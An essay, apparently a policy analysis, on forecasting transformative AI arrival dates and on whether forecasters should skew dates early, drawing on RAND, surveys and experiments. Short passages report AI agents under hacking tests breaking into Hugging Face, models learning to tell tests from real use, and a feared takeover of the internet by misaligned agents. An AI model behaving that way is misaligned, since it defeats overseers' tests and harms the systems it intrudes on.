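Nobody can grade forecasts of transformative AI the way they grade benchmark forecasts, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that do resolve are also a biased sample, because a forecast is known to be too early once its predicted year passes without transformative AI, but none can be known to be too late until it arrives. A tally of failed arrival dates would therefore make forecasts look too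 early overall, even if most were too late.

Benchmark results could fill the gap if forecasters knew how to convert them into dates. A simple model in the AI Futures Project's August update shows what the conversion requires. It starts with the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, where 1 means no speedup. It assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace all of a company's programmers.

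Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 at the point of replacement, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up's excess over 1. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the excess over 1 would have to grow from 0.04 to 19. That would take almost nine doublings and move the date to spring 2030. If the present speed-up were 2 but the excess doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

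A surprisingly high benchmark score can therefore mean two things, and the forecaster can't tell which from one score. If AI is further along than she thought but improving at the rate she expected, each factor of two by which she underestimated it brings her date forward by one doubling time, five months in this example. If AI is improving faster than she thought, the whole remaining wait shrinks in proportion.

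She may also be measuring something that matters little for arrival. Epoch AI notes that people with long timelines need not expect slow progress on benchmarks, since they may think high scores are weak evidence that AI is close to matching humans at real work. This is a central disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. If AI beats a benchmark forecast, Lifland has more reason than Mechanize to forecast an earlier arrival.

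Progress can also vary greatly between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check now seems to be around 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks, when the author had expected about four times. But on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A large underestimate of AI on one kind of task therefore doesn't show how soon it will do the rest of the work.

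A forecast can get most of its inputs right and still give a poor date. Cotra's 2020 model estimated when enough computing power to train transformative AI would become affordable. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, the writer Scott Alexander finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, a 30 percent rate multiplies efficiency by less than four, while a 200 percent rate multiplies it by 243. Checking her spending forecasts would not have revealed this error.

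The evidence supports correcting some forecasts, but not moving everyone's timelines earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has reason to raise its near-term benchmark forecasts, since several have been too low. How many years earlier it should then move its median AGI forecast of 2050 depends on what the panel thinks benchmarks measure.

### Skews that nobody chose

The timelines that reach readers can lean early even if every forecaster reports her belief honestly. Suppose 20 forecasters publish medians one year apart, from 2028 to 2047. The middle of the group is between 2037 and 2038. If journalists write only about the four earliest, because a surprising date makes a better story, readers see only dates from 2028 to 2031 and come away with a date about eight years earlier than the middle of the group.

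How much this matters depends on how much forecasters disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Which expert a reader hears from therefore matters about as much as how unsure each expert is. They also find that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies, who get much more attention than the panel.

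Those companies have an interest in what people believe about timelines. A company raising money gains if investors think it is close to a breakthrough, while a company facing new regulation may gain if legislators think the breakthrough is far away. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls the prediction imprecise and argues that it probably won't come true.

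Even outside reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to study its research while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company then redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

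Having a stake in a forecast doesn't make it wrong, though, and company staff know things outsiders don't. METR's estimate of the acceleration relied partly on models Anthropic had not released. Zvi argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. A reader who discounts every company forecast as salesmanship also loses this information.

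Some of the skew toward early dates comes from conditions that readers overlook. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. It now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Since a slowdown can only delay AI, anyone who reads these dates as unconditional will expect AI too soon.

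The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the chance of the milestone to 10 percent. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 percent. A reader who misses the condition will think her overall probability is 50 percent. A slowdown is also plausible. Anthropic's chief executive called for one in September, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

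### Why a deliberate skew has no right size

How far a forecaster should deliberately skew her forecast early depends on how far her readers' impressions are already skewed. For example, a forecaster whose median wait is 10 years thinks a forecast that is a year too late is four times as bad as one that is a year too early. She therefore publishes 4.3 years as her forecast and hopes readers will plan for it.

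If other forecasts or an overlooked condition lead her readers to plan two years earlier than she says, they will plan for 2.3 years. Given her own probabilities, that date is best only if each year late is 13 times as bad as each year early. If the readers have instead heard mostly from sceptics and plan two years later than she says, they will plan for 6.3 years, which is best if each year late is about twice as bad. She meant to build in one view of how bad each error is, but she has unknowingly given some readers far too large a margin and others too small a one.

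A forecaster could correct for readers' existing bias if she knew what it was. But the bias differs between someone who saw a headline and someone who read the conditions, so no single published date would correct both. Her own belief may also be wrong in a direction she hasn't discovered, and she can't correct that error either, because she has no resolved forecasts of AI arrival to check her belief against.

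A deliberate skew also makes later corrections harder. Suppose a forecaster believes AI will arrive in 2035, publishes 2030, and it arrives in 2032. Her belief was three years too late, but readers see a published date that was two years too early. If they use that apparent error to correct her next forecast of a similar milestone, they will move it later, when her beliefs need to move earlier.

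## Whether a late forecast costs more than an early one

People who want forecasters to publish early dates assume that a forecast five years too late does more harm than one five years too early. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this assumption. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report, and these companies have a stake in how governments regulate AI, so readers have some reason to judge the arguments on their merits instead of trusting RAND's name. None of the arguments on either side includes a measurement of the harm the two errors do.

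### Missing safeguards and premature rules

If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050 and a government began preparing in the 2020s, that government will have paid early for technical staff, monitoring and ways of testing AI systems, but it can use them in the meantime. On this comparison, a forecast that is too late looks much worse than one that is too early.

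An incident in July 2026 shows what being unprepared can look like. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes a United Nations scientific panel's report on the incident. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned about the conditions that came together that summer. The panel also doubted that safeguards designed today would still work once agents could understand and plan around them.

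That doubt weakens the case for preparing very early. If safeguards designed in 2026 will not work against the agents of 2036, a government that prepares ten years too soon will have to replace much of what it built. Tests of AI capability also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A government therefore has to keep funding new tests. A team that costs $50 million a year costs $500 million over ten years of waiting. That may still be cheap compared with a serious accident, but each additional year of waiting adds another $50 million.

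Regulation can cost far more than a testing team. A compulsory $2 million audit takes 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 40 percent for a start-up with $5 million. Rules written too soon can therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Sarma and colleagues add that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few AI companies.

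Early rules may even make people less safe. Software that finds security holes helps attackers, but it also helps engineers fix the holes first. The 2026 International AI Safety Report highlights how hard it is to restrict harmful uses of AI without slowing defensive innovation, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. A government that restricts such software because it expects dangerous AI soon could leave hospitals and power companies easier to attack today.

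Nobody can count the inventions that researchers abandoned because of a rule. Sarma and colleagues think people give such losses too little weight because the losses are scattered and slow to appear, while a disaster is vivid and people can see who failed to prepare. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that late forecasts are obviously worse. But the benefits of preparation are hard to see too, since nobody reports an attack that a safeguard prevented. So we can't conclude that the losses from rules are larger than the harm from being unprepared just because they are hard to count.

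### What stops the argument from justifying any expense

Sarma and colleagues object that the asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Anyone who wants another billion dollars for safety can point to a catastrophe that would cost more than that. How much spending this reasoning can justify depends on how much harm preparation would prevent, how likely AI is to arrive in time for preparation to matter, and how quickly extra spending becomes less useful.

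The cost of a late forecast is only the harm that an accurate one would have prevented. If AI's arrival does $100 billion of damage and the best preparation would have prevented $10 billion of it, the late forecast cost $10 billion. The other $90 billion is a reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't justify spending more on that preparation, which would not have prevented it.

Suppose a ministry needs three years to prepare for AI and can start either now or in five years. It will be unprepared either way if AI arrives within three years, and ready either way if AI arrives more than eight years from now, so starting now helps only if AI arrives between those dates. The forecaster described earlier, with a median wait of 10 years, puts the chance of arrival within eight years at 41 percent, but 11 points of that fall in the first three years. The ministry should therefore base its decision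 on the remaining 30 percent, which is the chance that starting now will help. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines, and advise starting with those that governments can carry out quickly.

Finally, the first billion dollars usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose unprepared arrival would cause $100 billion of harm, and the first billion spent would prevent 10 percent of it. With a 30 percent chance that starting now matters, the expected benefit is $3 billion, so the spending is worthwhile. If each further billion prevents only 40 percent as much harm as the one before, the second has an expected benefit of $1.2 billion and the third only $0.48 billion, so the ministry should stop at $2 billion.

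The table shows what happens if the harm is larger. In the last column, returns fall more slowly, with the second billion preventing half as much as the first, the third billion one-third as much, and so on.

| Harm from unprepared arrival | Worthwhile spending if returns fall quickly | Worthwhile spending if returns fall slowly |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4 billion | $30 billion |
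| $10 trillion | $7 billion | $300 billion |

Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse raises the budget from $2 billion to $7 billion if returns on spending fall quickly, but raises it a hundredfold if they fall slowly, in which case the RAND objection is largely right. So anyone who defends a large safety budget by describing a larger catastrophe also needs evidence about what the extra money would achieve.

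Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm, which makes it almost unlimited. But money spent on AI risk can't be spent on preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which could also destroy humanity's future. Since each catastrophe could cause the same enormous loss, the choice again depends on how likely each one is and how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

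### The evidence dilemma

A government can also act too early in a way that has little to do with AI's arrival date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report drew on guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations.

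Someone who knew the exact date of transformative AI would still face this dilemma, because she would not know which safeguards would work. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a government had passed a law in 2024 allowing companies to release any model that passed a fixed set of tests. It would now be relying on a method that had become less trustworthy, even if it had correctly forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

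The harm from this kind of mistake depends largely on how easily it can be undone. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies could relax those safeguards if later tests were reassuring. A law is harder to reverse, particularly once companies have spent money complying with it and would object to competitors being spared the expense. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Given that range, a government has good reason to prefer measures it can easily reverse.

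### Why the answer varies by decision

Sarma and colleagues recommend different timeline assumptions for different kinds of policy. For security, they say governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so governments need the staff and access to test models before release. Lacking that capacity when it is needed would do far more harm than building it too soon.

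That reasoning holds for testing because testing is fairly cheap, but it doesn't apply to every security measure. A ban on publishing powerful models would affect far more people than a testing team would, and if dangerous capabilities turned out to be twenty years away, the ban would burden them for all that time. A security ministry could sensibly use the same forecast for both, but plan its testing around an early date and its bans around a later one.

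Sarma and colleagues recommend that support for research, computing infrastructure and training continue regardless of timelines. Research programmes take years to mature, and a government that cuts funding whenever forecasts lengthen loses people it cannot quickly rehire. If a policy stays the same whatever the forecast, neither kind of forecasting error matters much for it. But the recommendation assumes that the United States should try to lead in AI. Someone who thinks the race to lead is the main danger would want this spending to depend on timelines too.

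Sarma and colleagues would wait for observable effects on jobs, wages and productivity before starting economic adjustment measures, such as help for workers who lose their jobs. A government that pays to retrain accountants ten years before AI affects accounting may train them for the wrong work. But retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job require years of legislation and administration, so governments have to set them up before the job losses begin. Sarma and colleagues warn that rapid automation could overwhelm even these programmes. A legislature can set up an enhanced unemployment scheme early, at modest cost, but start the payments only when unemployment rises.

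Waiting for observable effects also requires someone to act on them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners abandon long-timeline assumptions if, for example, AI systems automate more than half of AI research. But they advise against treating such indicators as automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

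For an individual, expecting AI too early can easily be the more expensive mistake. Suppose a 25-year-old is considering a six-year degree that costs $60,000 a year in fees and lost earnings, or $360,000 in total. If AI does not disrupt her profession, the degree would raise her pay by $40,000 a year for 30 years, or $1.2 million, so skipping it would leave her $840,000 worse off. If she takes the degree and AI removes the whole pay advantage just as she graduates, she loses the $360,000.

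She therefore loses $840,000 if she skips the degree because she wrongly expects AI soon, and $360,000 if she takes it because she wrongly expects AI late. If these were the only two outcomes and she cared only about money, she should take the degree unless she thought the chance of early disruption was above 70 percent. If AI arrives in between, the degree pays for itself as long as her higher pay lasts at least nine years. For this decision she should plan around a later date than her median, even if she also thinks her government should plan around an earlier one. A forecaster who published an early date to hurry the government would be giving her bad advice about the degree.

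### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on forecasts of this kind. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide governments. There are no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory for calculating the risk, and a forecaster's success at predicting elections tells us little about her skill at predicting an unprecedented event. They think a government should not impose burdensome restrictions because of estimates that reasonable people can reject.

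Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* challenges the assumption that preparing early does little harm. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. On this view, some measures meant for imminent superintelligence would be harmful. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would also make everyone dependent on those companies and leave fewer people able to find and fix the models' weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience instead, the capacity to cope with many kinds of unexpected developments.

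One reply is that waiting also depends on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if timelines are long. A minister who refuses to consider any probability of early arrival still has to decide whether to fund a retraining programme this year, and if she delays it, she is acting as though early arrival were unlikely.

Another reply is that slow adoption offers little protection against dangers that don't depend on adoption. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a dangerous capability does little harm until someone overcomes the practical obstacles to using it, such as obtaining materials and a laboratory to make a pathogen. Sarma and colleagues accept this point, citing them, but would still base security policy mainly on what AI systems have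 been shown to do. The disagreement is partly about how large those obstacles are, and experiments could help settle that without a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

The two sides disagree about AI's future, but Sarma and colleagues also favour measures that would be useful in many futures, such as technical expertise in government. Measures such as tight restrictions on open models are harder to judge, because they would help a great deal if AI arrived soon but do lasting damage if it didn't. Calling for resilience doesn't settle whether to adopt them. A government still has to judge whether early arrival is likely enough to justify risking the damage.

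### Did Open Philanthropy's long timelines do harm?

Most arguments about late forecasts concern future harm, but a dispute over Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, concerns harm that may already have occurred. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the foundation relied on badly mistaken timelines, let them control its funding and promoted them at the expense of better ones. His main example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which put the median date for transformative AI at 2050. He recalls staff telling him in person that views like hers would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

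Yudkowsky compares the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. Someone is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, and a few people have begun to listen, when the passenger announces that his expert analysis gives a 10 percent chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. So Yudkowsky doesn't accept the foundation's statements about a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence. He thinks they did damage by making an emergency sound like a remote possibility.

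Some replies dispute Yudkowsky's account of what people believed. His charge also covered effective altruists at Oxford, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. In the discussion of *Contradict my take* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant describes a 2017 exercise in which eight people, including staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their probability distributions for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035, and the group's median was 2034. This is good evidence against the claim that researchers at Oxford all expected AGI to take more than 30 years. It doesn't show that their shorter timelines influenced grants, which is what Yudkowsky asked critics to show.

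A LessWrong commenter on *Contradict my take* discusses the grants. The commenter says that many Open Philanthropy staff thought their work could achieve more if AI arrived soon, so they concentrated on those scenarios. The commenter also has the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10 percent. If so, the foundation published a late median but planned around an earlier date, and much of the harm Yudkowsky alleges would not have come through its own spending. Yudkowsky answers that funders who think a danger is distant tend to pay for papers "just in case", and that such papers often do more harm than good.

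Neither side lists the grants the foundation would have made with a shorter timeline, or shows what they would have achieved. Yudkowsky also led an organisation that was seeking the foundation's money, and several of the foundation's defenders describe its work as insiders. His charge remains plausible, especially the part about public influence, because a respected funder's forecast can affect people who never apply to it for a grant. But the discussion doesn't establish how much harm the forecast did.

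The other forecasts the foundation could have used also matter. One commenter points out that Cotra's 2020 report forecast that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. If the foundation had deferred to them, it would probably have planned for slower progress.

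A LessWrong commenter also recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, but if it is accurate, they withheld early dates because they thought publishing them would do harm, which is the opposite of what advocates of an early skew recommend.

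Other critics reply that short forecasts can be just as wrong. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one commenter reads as a median of late 2028. The commenter guesses that Cotra's 2050 median for transformative AI would have implied a median of about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without them. If such an AI is still far off in the 2040s, Yudkowsky's dates will look worse than hers. Yudkowsky replies that he was mainly saying nobody knew the date, and that "I don't know" is better than a detailed model built on false premises.

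Suppose we nevertheless compare 2030, the date in his bet, with the 2056 that the commenter attributes to Cotra. If a year too early is as bad as a year too late, his date is the better forecast if AI arrives before 2043, and hers is better if it arrives later. If a year too late is four times as bad, his date is better for any arrival before about 2051, even one 20 years after his date. Critics who count only how many years each forecast missed by are therefore assuming that both errors are equally bad, and those who think a late forecast is far worse will blame Cotra even if her date turns out to be much closer.

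## Whether an earlier date makes people prepare

Publishing an earlier date helps only if people hear it, believe it, become concerned and then act usefully. If half of those remaining drop out at each of these four steps, only one person in sixteen ends up better prepared.

A minister might never see the date, or might see it next to several later ones. She might trust her own advisers instead. She might believe the date but assume that the danger will fall on another department, or take it seriously and pass a bad law. The midwife avoids most of these problems because the parents have only one midwife, listen to her, and know what to pack.

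### Menon and Zhang's test of three dates

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether nearer dates change people's minds. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which said "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. They ran the survey in March 2024, so the nearest date was about two years away.

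According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each text described expert predictions that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group saw no timeline. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's. They also rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about losing work, and their support for several policies.

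Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about job loss, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled everyone who had read a date, that group was more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences. Participants also barely changed their estimates of when job losses would come, so many of them seem not to have believed the date they read.

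Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a forecaster who leans early could lose part of her audience at the second step. But they didn't measure how much people trusted the experts' forecasts, so this explanation is a guess. The result also doesn't show that 2060 raised worry more than 2026 did, because two effects can be nearly the same size even when only one is statistically significant.

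The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two groups had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. A smaller shift could still matter across a whole electorate. But the nearest and furthest dates were 34 years apart, while a forecaster who skews 2035 to 2030 moves the date by only five years. If a 34-year difference had so little effect on support for retraining, a five-year difference would probably have less.

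The result may not carry over to other warnings. Participants read one short text once, whereas people who follow the news see forecasts repeatedly. The text was also about jobs, and people who are unconcerned about automation might react differently to a threat to their lives. Finally, the participants were ordinary adults, most of whom can do little about AI beyond voting and voicing their concerns, while advocates of an early skew mostly hope to influence officials, funders and companies.

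### Construal level theory

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory from psychology, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely, or socially more remote. A couple whose wedding is two years away thinks about celebrating with friends, but a week before it they think about the seating plan. By the same reasoning, an earlier date for AI should turn a vague worry about humanity's future into practical questions about staff and budgets.

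The evidence for the theory has recently become much weaker. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and many collaborators, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, the study repeated one of the original experiments with 2,941 people. The original experiment found an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, which would mean that the average person considering a distant event thinks more abstractly than 82 percent of those considering a near one. The new effect was 0.08, which lowers that figure to 53 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

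Neither distance in space nor distance in likelihood had a clear effect. Social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, which was the opposite of the prediction. That effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. These experiments measured how abstractly people think, not whether they prepare, so an earlier date could still prompt action in some other way. But a forecaster can no longer assume that naming a nearer year will make people think about AI more concretely.

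Personal detail seems to have more effect. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about living through a policy failure themselves. They ran two experiments. The first had 1,007 participants, and its scenario was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second had 894 participants, and its scenario was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. For comparison, some participants read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

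Writing the personal story made the danger feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy views varied much more. Compared with unrelated writing, support rose by 0.67 standard deviations for satellite security but by only 0.10 for science funding, too little to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the topic is less polarising. They had also replaced two questions about policy with seven, which may explain part of the difference.

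In the science experiment, the personal story raised support mainly among people who said they knew little about the subject, and it had almost no effect on the rest. If people respond to AI warnings the same way, vivid ones will have the least effect on the officials and funders who already follow the field.

Neither experiment tested the effect of changing a date. But they suggest that a forecaster who wants people to take early arrival seriously would do better to describe how it would affect them, and say how likely she thinks it is, than to make her forecast earlier.

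### From concern to action

Worried people often do nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly showed some respondents an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Everyone who saw a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, which largely removed the risk that they hadn't taken in the message.

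The pessimistic statement raised the share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a base of 64 percent. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by about three points. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. Elections and a government collapse took place in between, but people also hear most AI warnings amid competing news.

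Almost 43 percent of participants said they intended to sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 percent signed one on the website. The survey's design may explain part of the gap, since the link appeared only at the end. Battiston and colleagues didn't vary the date of AI's arrival, so their experiment shows how rarely concern led to action, but not whether an earlier date would lead more people to act.

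Evidence about officials is much thinner. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, but an opinion survey can't show whether an official would have acted differently if a forecaster had named an earlier year. Sarma and colleagues think decision makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still doesn't know whether she can change that. If they're right, moving a date from 2033 to 2030 wouldn't solve this problem, but forecasting how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices might.

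Sarma and colleagues say that forecasts of rapid progress bring in money and talent, but they don't measure how much. The dispute over Open Philanthropy suggests that a funder's spending doesn't always closely follow the date it publishes.

People choosing careers probably respond more readily, because they can change their own plans without anyone's permission, so it is important that they respond well. Suppose a safety researcher can choose between two projects that would run until AI arrives. The quick one produces one unit of useful work per year, starting now, and the slow one produces nothing for three years and then three units per year. The forecaster whose median wait is 10 years publishes 4.3 years, and the researcher treats that as her deadline. By then the quick project would produce 4.3 units and the slow one 3.9, so she picks the quick one.

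The slow project does better if AI takes longer than 4.5 years, which has a 79 percent chance of happening by the forecaster's own estimate. If AI arrives after 10 years, the quick project will have produced 10 units and the slow one 21. The researcher believed the date, became concerned and acted on it, but the skew still made her less useful.

### Complacency and resignation

The main argument for skewing forecasts early is that people who think they have plenty of time will put off preparing. A ministry with a hospital crisis this year will not assign its best staff to a problem expected in 2050, and in 2040 it may have another crisis. Each delay looks reasonable at the time, so the ministry can keep delaying until too little time remains.

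The public seems to expect slower progress than specialists do. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would achieve 80 percent success on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

This gap is a reason to tell people what experts think, but it is little reason to skew the forecast, because the experts' honest date is already seven years earlier than the public's. If people ignore that date, a forecaster who wants to skew it has to explain why they would believe an even earlier one.

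Slow institutions also need a long warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. If a government needs eight years to prepare for AI in 2035, somebody has to persuade it by 2027. But a forecaster can give the government more time by warning it in 2026, and still say 2035. Naming an earlier year would only make the government think it has less time.

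A skewed date might still help if the ministry follows a crude rule. Suppose that in 2026 it prepares only for events it expects within its five-year budget plan, which ends in 2031. It would not prepare if given an honest forecast of 2035 or a skewed one of 2032, but it would add AI to the plan if told 2030. The effect of a skew therefore depends on the ministry's cutoff, and a forecaster who guesses the cutoff wrong misleads the ministry without changing what it does. The forecaster could address the same problem without a false date by telling the ministry that work due in 2035 has to start in 2027.

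A date can also be so near that people give up. If the ministry thinks it needs three years to prepare and hears that AI will arrive in one, it may decide that nothing it starts now would be ready in time. Avery Goods, a doctoral candidate in American politics at the University of Michigan, finds that people with an apocalyptic mindset are significantly less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. Goods warns that this could be self-fulfilling, because people who accept a bad outcome as fate withdraw from the politics that might prevent it.

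The research concerns apocalyptic thinking in general, not AI timelines, and the causation could be reversed: people who have already given up on politics could become more inclined to expect the worst. Still, it is a reason for forecasters not to assume that more alarm always brings more preparation. If a late date makes people complacent and an early one makes them resigned, the most useful date is somewhere in between, and it is different for a ministry that needs six months to prepare than for one that needs six years.

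Some people will react to a very near date by rushing instead of giving up. A legislature that expects AI within a year has no time to consult engineers or test a rule on a small scale, and badly designed rules can do lasting harm.

### The racing objection

Forecasts can also affect when AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a computer chip was growing. The Semiconductor Industry Association built its technology roadmaps around the trend so that chip makers, investors and governments could plan research and spending together. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the trend.

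This was useful for chip makers, but with AI the same process would bring forward the danger that some people fear. If investors read that transformative AI will arrive in 2029, they may fund the data centres that make it possible, and a company may hurry because it expects its rivals to do so.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity by insisting that AGI was near. He says they also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. His example is a dispute in which Amodei refused to supply AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus thinks the hype may be part of the reason Hegseth was so aggressive.

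The race followed the warnings, but that doesn't show that the warnings caused it. Investors could also see how fast AI companies' sales were growing, and they had heard short timelines from the companies' own leaders. One more early date from a research group may have had very little effect.

Marcus also argues that the short timelines were badly wrong, but the racing objection doesn't depend on that, because an accurate early forecast gives a government at least as good a reason to race as a mistaken one. If an honest forecast encourages racing, the forecaster can reply that people are entitled to know what she believes and that hiding it would also do harm. She can't defend a date she has skewed early this way, because any extra racing comes from a claim she doesn't believe.

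Early dates can also support calls to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. He worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He therefore proposed that companies improve their models more slowly.

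Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. Now that they can study capable models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A reader who thought dangerous AI was 20 years away could accept his reasoning and conclude that it was too soon to slow down.

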